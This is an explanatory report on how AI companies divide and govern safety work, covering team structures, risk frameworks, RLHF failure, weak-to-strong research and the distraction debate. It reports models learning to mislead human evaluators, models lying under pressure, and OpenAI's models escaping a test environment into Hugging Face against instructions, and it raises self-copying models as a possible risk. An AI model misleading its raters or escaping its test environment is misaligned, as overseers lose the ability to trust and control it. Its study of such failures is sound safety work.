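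Anthropic gave the trust somewhat more power in April 2026, according to its change log. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need the trust's approval. Outside review is required if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

The trust also generally elects and removes a majority of the board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The founders are to hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

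In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical that Anthropic's trust provides much protection. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he writes looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders a more direct role in releases, because its board's safety committee can delay a release, while the trust's main power is over who sits on Anthropic's board.

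On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

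Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this as a pause in general release, but Amodei's own words in the same passage are about training. Unlike a pause in release, a delay in training holds back models that a company might use only internally.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

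### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, set up an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment in February 2024. It combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers, under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. That August, its members described the structure in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Three of the groups correspond well to OpenAI's three teams:

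- Gemini Safety worked on safety training for the current Gemini models.
- Frontier Safety developed and ran tests for dangerous capabilities.
- AGI Alignment looked for ways to supervise and understand much more capable systems.

Google DeepMind put its tests for emerging risks and its research on future risks in a single team, AGI Safety and Alignment, whereas OpenAI had separated them. Another Google DeepMind group studied how to align models with people who hold different values, which doesn't fall under any one time horizon.

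At Google DeepMind, too, staff outside the model teams tested Gemini before release, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results. In technical reports on the 2025 Gemini models, Google said the council informed release decisions but did not say it made them. The review bodies were also divided partly by time horizon, with a separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealing with extreme risks from future systems.

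Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks, instead groups those risks by type. The September 2025 version covers misuse (including for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), automated AI research, and misalignment. When a model approaches a dangerous capability level, the framework calls for a response plan, which bodies such as the two councils review. Google DeepMind may have reorganised since 2025, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026.

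### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta had a Responsible AI team from 2019 until November 2023, when it broke the team up. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The breakup came more than two years before OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive.

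In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta will not release a model it rates as high risk until it has reduced the risk, and it stops developing a model if it rates the risk as critical. Company leaders decide on release. In 2025 Meta also gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is named for what it is trying to build and is not a counterpart to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

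Microsoft assigns AI policy and product testing to separate teams. The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, sets company-wide policy and reviews sensitive uses of AI. The AI Red Team, formed in 2018, looks for weaknesses in products before release. Microsoft's 2025 framework for frontier models covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and requires executive officers or their delegates to make deployment decisions.

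In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. He said it would build "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control. Unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team, this team is responsible for building the technology as well as making it safe.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It planned to assign "risk owners", people responsible for particular dangers. For loss of control, xAI measured how often its present models lied under pressure, using a test called MASK, and set a limit of less than half the time. That is a lenient limit, and honesty in such a test is at best indirect evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

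### Safe Superintelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Ilya Sutskever, the former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. The company's only aim was to build a safe superintelligence, and it planned no other product before then. Because it had no customers to protect, it had little work to do on current harms, and the whole company could specialise in future risks. It had no separate safety team, and its founders said they would advance safety and capability research together, with safety always ahead.

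Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute that builds its own models, published a risk framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The framework sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no system should cross. The laboratory also tested models for abilities such as deception and self-replication, treating loss of control as something to measure in existing systems.

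### The developers compared

The table gives Anthropic's arrangements as of late 2026 and the other developers' as of 2025. Where an entry is "unclear", somebody at the company may still do the work.

| Developer | Harm from products | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Systems beyond human ability | Release decision | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Frontier Red Team and Safeguards | Alignment, which also works on current models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Method and kind of risk |
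| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety and responsibility staff | Frontier Safety | AGI Alignment | Councils advise; final decision unclear | Horizon, within one organisation |
| Meta | Staff within product groups | Staff working under its Frontier AI Framework | Unclear | Company leaders | Stage of development |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI sets the rules | AI Red Team, among others | Superintelligence team, which also builds the systems | Executive officers or delegates | Stage of development |
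| xAI | Unclear | "Risk owners" planned | Loss-of-control tests on current models | Unclear | Kind of risk |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product | Unclear | The whole company | Unclear | One horizon only |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | The laboratory's researchers | Loss-of-control tests on current models | Unclear | Kind of risk |

Only Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence divide safety work mainly by time horizon, and Safe Superintelligence does so by leaving out current harms and emerging risks. Anthropic organises its teams largely by method and its policies by kind of risk. xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also sort by kind of risk, although their frameworks give less detail about who does the work. Microsoft and Meta are harder to place because they sort severe risks by kind in their frameworks but assign work by stage of development. Microsoft separates writing rules from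 testing products, and Meta puts safety staff with the people building its products.

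## The arguments for separate teams and for safety inside model development

Supporters of separate safety teams at AI companies argue that current harms, emerging risks and future risks call for such different work that one group can't do all of it well. Supporters of integration want safety staff to work alongside the people who train the models, because problems first appear during training, when someone can still fix them. A company could accept both views because they are about different questions, although people often treat them as opposites.

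### The case for a team for each category

Thezvi read OpenAI's three categories as three tasks with different solutions, which is mainly a point about methods. The tasks also call for different evidence. A team that looks after a released chatbot has plenty of evidence from user complaints and from monitoring software that flags abuse, and it can check whether the number of cases falls after a fix.

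A team working on emerging risks wants to prevent the harm from ever happening, so it can't wait for reports. It needs tests of what a model could help someone do, and people who know enough biology or hacking to design them. Even good tests miss some abilities because, as thezvi pointed out, no small group of testers can draw out a model's abilities the way the whole internet will after release. A company therefore has to extrapolate from the test results and set its limits lower than the results alone would suggest.

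Future risks have produced few incidents to learn from, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to rely on theory or experiment on existing models set up to resemble the future problem in some respect.

The deadlines differ too. Someone has to deal with abuse of a live product within hours or days. Tests for dangerous capabilities have to keep pace with training, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them each time the effective computing power used to train a model doubled. Research on superintelligence has no outside deadline, and OpenAI set the four-year deadline for Superalignment itself. If the same people do all three jobs, they will tend to put off the work that isn't needed soon, and this can go on for years without anyone deciding to drop it. A separate team avoids this problem if managers don't assign its members more urgent work.

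Outsiders can also hold a named team to account. The Next Web made this argument in an August 2026 article on the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. Under the old structure, a named team had to say when a model had reached a critical threshold, and regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold it responsible afterwards. The article also warned that no single team now had the whole picture. A company could get much of the same accountability by publicly naming one person for each danger.

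### Why human feedback may fail

The main technical argument that OpenAI gave for a team on future risks was that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails once people can't judge a model's work. In its usual form, the method has three steps:

1. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences.
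3. They train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The original model thus learns to give answers that people approve of. This is what developers want only as long as people can recognise a good answer.

Suppose a model writes short programs, and the people checking them approve 95% of the correct ones and 15% of the faulty ones (the numbers here are made up). Getting a program right raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points, which is a strong incentive. If the programs are instead too long to read properly, people might approve 70% of the correct ones and 65% of the faulty ones, and the incentive shrinks to 5 points. If a confident explanation then raises approval of a faulty program to 80%, the model scores better with a faulty program and a confident explanation than with a correct program and a plain description.

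More training then makes the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Ratings go up, so developers who look only at ratings see an improvement.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check. *IIIc. Superalignment*, from Situational Awareness, compares the problem to first graders trying to supervise people with several doctorates, but it grants that human feedback works very well for putting basic limits on current systems.

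Researchers have already seen a version of this failure in ordinary models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an imperfect reward to answer questions or write programs learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong. To test whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers repeated the training with an accurate one, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test.

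Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the imperfect reward. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, the reward did not encourage the models to give good explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

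This supports OpenAI's diagnosis, but the remedy works only if someone already has the right answers, and perhaps nobody has them for work beyond human ability. The experiments also weaken the case for leaving the problem to a team that works on future risks, because if present models mislead the people who rate them, the team that works on current products has its own reasons to fix that.

### An experiment with a weak supervisor

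*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is an example of research on a stand-in. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much stronger model stands in for the superhuman system. The researchers train the strong model on the weak model's labels, some of which are wrong, to test whether it merely copies those mistakes or does better than the weak model.

One way to score such an experiment is to measure how much of the gap between the two models closes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

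In the experiments, strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors, but simple training left them far short of their full abilities. The researchers added an "auxiliary confidence loss", which trains the strong model to favor its own confident answers when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. With this change, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, with a supervisor only about as good as GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 also solved hard problems that the supervisor had failed.

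*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* went further in the same direction. Its method has the strong model estimate whether it already knows an answer, and drops the weak supervisor's label if the label might do harm. This worked better than always using the labels. But the authors judged in 2025 that existing approaches were still far from recovering strong models' full capabilities.

A product team would have had little reason to start this work, because it didn't fix a complaint or help decide on a release, and nobody knows how closely GPT-2 supervising GPT-4 resembles a person supervising a superintelligence. This is a fair argument for having specialists, but not for having them work far from model development, since the experiments required researchers to train GPT-4 itself.

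### Whether lessons carry over to the next model

The need for a separate team on future risks also depends on how much people can learn about later models from today's. In its post on safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that it prefers to take incremental steps and keep measuring, instead of working backwards from hypothetical end states. It had given a reason in an early 2023 post on planning for AGI, where it said it hoped that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the danger of having only one chance to get things right. If each model differs only a little from the last, the people working on current models will learn most of what they need for the next one.

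Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that this works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could count on that, because some of its systems might differ a lot from anything it had released. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said gradual releases may expose the public to harmful abilities before the company has dealt with them. thezvi also worried about abrupt changes, because a method that relies on experience is most likely to fail in the most dangerous cases.

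In the same post on safety and alignment, OpenAI was cautious about relying on small steps, calling lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive". That seems enough to justify having some people work on problems that current models don't yet have, but not enough to determine how many people a company should assign to them.

### The case for safety inside model development

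Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a practical reason for merging safety and research in July 2026. In the memo that Zeff reported, he told staff that coordinating safety work was harder than ever because the company was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. A safety team that receives a finished model just before launch has little time to test it and even less time to get changes made.

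In a separate statement to Wired, Chen said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument is that people close to training see problems earlier and can still change the model. During training, they can remove bad data, rewrite a task that rewards cheating, or stop the run. After training, the company can still add filters, limit access or delay the release, but fixing the model itself usually means training it further.

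A check before release may also come too late, because a model could attack the company's own network before any customer receives it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes growing risks from developing and testing models inside the company, and promises stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, supports part of this argument. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw early signs in late May, about six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those signs. People close to the work did see the problem early, but that did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop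 a run.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the changes to Preparedness in August in terms similar to Chen's. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

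Brockman explained the idea further in September in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", sets standards for each and tries to advance them together. He also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. If he is right, a research executive has a selfish reason to take them seriously, because weak safety work would delay the next model.

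Chen and Brockman were explaining their own company's reorganisation, and Brockman spoke as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. They gave reasons to expect better results from integration, but no evidence that it has produced them. The Next Web, though critical of the change, gives an argument for it that doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them. Many security organisations have moved analysts in with engineers for that reason.

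Supporters of integration can also quote the early 2023 post, in which OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4 later that year fits this claim well.

But the remark is about research, and it doesn't imply that safety staff should report to the head of research. OpenAI itself set up Superalignment as a separate team a few months later. The same passage says that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, and no one can check whether that is happening without distinguishing the two.

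### Builders, checkers and auditors

The main objection to integration is that safety staff lose their independence. According to The Next Web, critics of the July merger say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Someone whose boss wants to launch a model within days may find it hard to write that it isn't ready.

Banks and other companies have long had this problem, and many use a scheme called the "three lines of defence". The people who build and sell a product manage its risks, a second group helps and checks them, and a third group audits both. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could use this scheme. The table follows his assignment of the jobs and adds the weaknesses he lists from experience in other industries.

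| Group | Job | Who does it in an AI company | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Develop the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or technology chief | Companies may reward them for profit over caution |
| Checkers | Give expert help, monitor the builders and challenge them | Risk management, legal and compliance teams | They may be too close to the builders, or lack the skill to challenge them |
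| Auditors | Assess both groups and report to the board | An internal audit team, independent of management | They depend on individual skill and may step in too late |

Chen's argument fits the first row well. Schuett wants the people closest to a risk to be responsible for managing it, so having safety specialists work with the builders is an improvement. It becomes a problem if a company moves its checkers in with the builders and doesn't replace them. Chen's and Brockman's reasons support having safety staff inside model development, but they don't show that a company needs no checkers outside it.

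OpenAI's former safety teams are hard to place in the table. Preparedness looked like a checker because it measured the dangers of models that other people built. But Schuett thinks AI companies should probably not use technical safety teams as checkers, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

The Safety Advisory Group is a clearer example because it reviews reports on models' capabilities, as OpenAI explains in a safety update. Its independence depends on its members, who come from across the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the group and oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

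Auditors matter to the board because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett wrote in 2022 that research labs of OpenAI's size usually had no internal audit team, and he followed up with *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Outside auditors can do some of this work, as when the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the alignment problems behind the Hugging Face incident. But outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them secret projects, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Integrating safety into model development doesn't rule out audits, and in its early 2023 post OpenAI supported independent audits before new systems were released.

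A team can also be independent without having the power to stop something. In the usual version of the scheme, checkers monitor and challenge, and auditors report, but neither group has a veto. thezvi criticised OpenAI's 2023 framework because only the company's leadership and board could stop a release. thezvi would have also required Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group to approve any risky release, and would have given all four groups an emergency stop. thezvi compared the framework to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but couldn't prevent.

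In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines scheme said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. Such studies are difficult because researchers can't randomly assign companies to different structures, and companies apply the scheme in different ways. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 audit chiefs in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and perceived risk is a weak measure of actual risk.

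Some critics also object in principle that the extra layers create a false sense of security, because when several people share responsibility, none of them fully takes it. Others point out that checkers may see only what the builders choose to show them. The second criticism supports integration, since a checker who never sees the training process can't know what is missing from a report. A sensible company would probably want safety staff among the builders and other people to check the conclusions of those staff.

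### Two separate decisions

Whether to divide safety work by time horizon and whether to keep it apart from model development are separate decisions. Companies have tried all four combinations, although some examples fit only roughly.

| | Apart from model development | Inside model development |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided by horizon** | OpenAI in late 2023, though its chief scientist co-led Superalignment | OpenAI in July 2026, when Safety Systems and alignment were separate groups under one research executive |
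| **Not divided by horizon** | Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in products before release | Meta from November 2023, when most of its Responsible AI team joined the group building generative AI products |

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under research but left most of the groups in place. In August, it described a change in how to divide the work on emerging risks. A person could reasonably support one of these changes and oppose the other.

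The human-feedback argument supports having specialists on future risks. Those specialists may do better work inside research, where they have access to the strongest models. They still need protection from urgent product work, but a group inside research can get that by having its own staff and budget. Independence matters most for the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. It matters much less for someone who invents a better training method, as long as somebody else tests the result.

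Any division of the work can also let a danger go unnoticed. Schuett describes how nobody may be responsible for a risk, or how two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with it. A model that copies itself out of the company could be missed in this way, since it concerns security staff, capability testers and alignment researchers. Schuett would accept some duplicated work to avoid missing catastrophic risks.

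## The arguments that the division distorts priorities

Two groups of critics say that sorting AI safety into current harms, emerging risks and future risks leads companies to prioritize the wrong work. One group thinks future risks get too much attention and that companies use them to avoid scrutiny. The other thinks companies neglect future risks because nobody pays for protection against them. Both complaints could be true of the same company, because the first is mostly about what companies say in public and the second about how they spend money.

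### Future risks as a distraction

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four signatories, including AI researcher Timnit Gebru and linguist Emily Bender, had together written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, but objected that it focused on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and ignored three harms already under way: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

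The journal Nature made a similar argument in an editorial that June, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023).

Critics argue that if legislators and journalists spend their time on extinction, they have less for people whom AI is hurting now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, summarizes another worry of Nature's editors, that doomsday talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Gebru and colleagues wanted to hear from gig workers, artists and the people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs.

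Critics also argue that warning about speculative risks promotes the product, because a company that says its software might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the software is extremely powerful. Gebru and colleagues added that people who see a program as an agent may blame it, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

Legislators then write rules for the wrong problem. An article in Scientific American accused AI companies of publishing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". For example, a law that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities would not cover a simple program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear which media are synthetic, and answer for their products' output.

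The statement by Gebru and colleagues and the Nature editorial came out before OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, but their argument also applies to a company with a team for future risks. The company can present the team as proof that it is responsible while its current products keep harming people.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into premises and found most of its causal claims unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not entirely neutral. They accept that investment in AI grew alongside talk of extinction, but think ChatGPT probably caused both. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down risks, so executives don't need talk of extinction to gain influence. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, someone worried about present harms could prioritize cleaning bias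 out of training data, which could be useless to someone worried about extinction.

The law professor Peter Salib also doubts that warnings are a form of advertising. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he writes that companies don't normally market a product by telling customers it might kill them. This is a fair point about customers, but investors and job applicants may react differently to the warning.

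The Californian bill SB 1047 is a useful test of the claim that talk of catastrophe protects companies from regulation. The bill would have imposed safety rules on the most powerful models, and it was backed by groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with extinction. OpenAI opposed it, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage. In this case, fear of future risks led to a bill that OpenAI didn't want, and a version of the distraction argument helped to defeat it.

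### Price's reply to Nature

Price answers Nature's editors that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Nature and the Machines*, an earlier version of the essay, Price and Connelly (2023) give the example of emergency rooms, which already follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone with a serious heart problem.

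Price's main example is the Challenger launch, which killed the shuttle's crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside would therefore have to be extremely sure that it is tiny, and Price thinks Nature's editors can't have had the expertise to be that sure. On this view, even a long list of present harms can't justify setting the danger aside, because it is no evidence about the size of future harms.

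The rule could be too strict, though. If acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's target for a crew of seven would become roughly 1 in 100 trillion for eight billion people, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. Price acknowledges this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

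That reply depends on whose estimates one trusts. Price would listen to the experts raising the alarm, and considers attacks on their motives irrelevant unless the attacks bear on their credibility. Gebru and colleagues think motives matter here, because academics in the field largely depend on Silicon Valley for money.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats the estimates themselves as one of the root differences. People who worry about loss of control generally expect uncontrollable systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while their critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Price's rule means the critics need to be very confident, though it can't show who is right.

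Price and Connelly also call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. People can, but a company still has to decide how many of its safety staff should work on each category. Price acknowledges that money and time are limited. He proposes studying short-term and long-term risks together and avoiding inefficient specialisation, which gives little support to having separate teams.

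### What "near-term" implies

Critics object partly to the terms themselves. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can suggest that the people who prioritize it are short-sighted. Bristow and colleagues call the term potentially belittling and also inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" makes the people who use it sound farsighted. Critics also object to using "safety" only for the risk of extinction, since a biased system in law enforcement threatens the safety of the people it affects. "Current harms" is a better term than "near-term", but it can still make an old injustice sound like a fault that the next version of a system will fix.

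Priorities also depend on values. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers tend to prioritize people who already carry the heaviest burdens, while those concerned with superintelligence mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. So two people could agree on how likely each harm is and still divide a budget differently.

### The distraction argument in 2026

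Gebru now puts more emphasis on legal liability. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", an industry's control of the rules that should restrain it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

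Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the same criticism of Anthropic's safety policy. She says it has concentrated on distant catastrophes since its first version, at the expense of harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. The policy is about catastrophes, but Anthropic has a separate usage policy and a Safeguards team for fraud and other everyday abuse. A better test of her criticism would be whether that team has the staff and authority to do its job.

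Some writers on the political left, where the distraction argument is popular, now reject it. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) disagrees with those who dismiss warnings as "criti-hype", or criticism that helps sell the product. He points to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, so AI companies would gain little from it.

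Phillips also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models went online despite explicit instructions not to. The incident makes it harder to call loss of control imaginary, although escaping a test environment is far less serious than human extinction. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) concludes that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

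### Safety work that does not sell

The best-known complaint that OpenAI neglected future risks came from Jan Leike, the co-leader of Superalignment, when he resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his statement that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

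Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. The subjects he listed as neglected included superalignment, which was his own team's work, but also security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact. Some of what he wanted would have helped with current harms too.

One argument is that a company might behave this way because of commercial incentives. Work on current harms helps sell a product, because customers may leave a chatbot that insults them or leaks their data. Work on emerging risks can also help a company make money, since it may need test results before it can release a model. But nobody is yet buying a way to control superintelligence, and the research uses chips that could train or run a product. If chips are scarce, managers can cut this research without losing customers.

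Incentives may also affect what staff believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI a month before Leike, told Goldman that AI companies naturally conclude that humanity will benefit if they win the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

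If the argument is right, companies should cut work on future risks first, but not every case fits. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which was not focused on superintelligence, six months before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI had also replaced its trust and safety team by the end of 2023. Perhaps companies are quick to reorganise any safety team that slows down products, whichever category of risk it works on.

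### Whether departures are evidence

Salib argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the researchers' departures from OpenAI were a warning sign. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone who believed that AI could threaten humanity, because it had the best models to study, ample resources, and a good position from which to warn others. He concluded that the researchers who left must have decided that OpenAI no longer supported their work.

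Salib considers other explanations. If superalignment had become unnecessary, Salib argues, Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. OpenAI's managers might have honestly changed their minds about the danger, but Salib thinks it would still be irresponsible to disband the team within a year of creating it, especially if the chief scientist and other safety experts remained worried.

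Salib's argument has some gaps. He describes only Leike as resigning explicitly in protest, so Sutskever's reasons are less certain. Researchers who join a rival developer, as Schulman did with Anthropic, also give up less than Salib assumes. The public mostly hears from unhappy employees, because content ones seldom announce why they are staying. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff were still there.

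Leike's resignation is stronger evidence than most resignations because he made a specific complaint about computing power, which others can compare with OpenAI's promise to his team. A resignation without such a detail shows that someone was unhappy but reveals little about why.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denied that the work had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research and had begun weeks earlier. Even Kokotajlo partly confirmed this, telling Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

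Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Brockman then answered more fully in a joint post, which a developers' forum copied under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that nobody can imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales" and accepted that safety might delay releases.

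They argue that researchers learn more from real models than from imagined ones. According to Axios, the same idea was behind OpenAI's strategy of releasing its technology widely so that flaws would show up quickly.

The history of the field supports them up to a point. Leike helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots useful, and Goldman notes that researchers working on AGI safety produced some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models. These examples also weaken the argument from commercial incentives, because research with a distant aim can turn out to be very valuable commercially.

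But managers can't know in advance which project will pay off in this way. Researchers who move to product-minded teams will probably find it easier to continue projects that also improve the current model. Research that would matter only for superintelligence is most likely to disappear, even if everyone keeps a job and the company can truthfully say the work goes on.

### The criticism of Anthropic

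Until 2026, researchers who resigned in public mostly criticised OpenAI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk then surged and that the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

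Nate Soares criticised the same belief in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares, who posts as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that created the race. He adds that when an interviewer asked Amodei about the danger, Amodei said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

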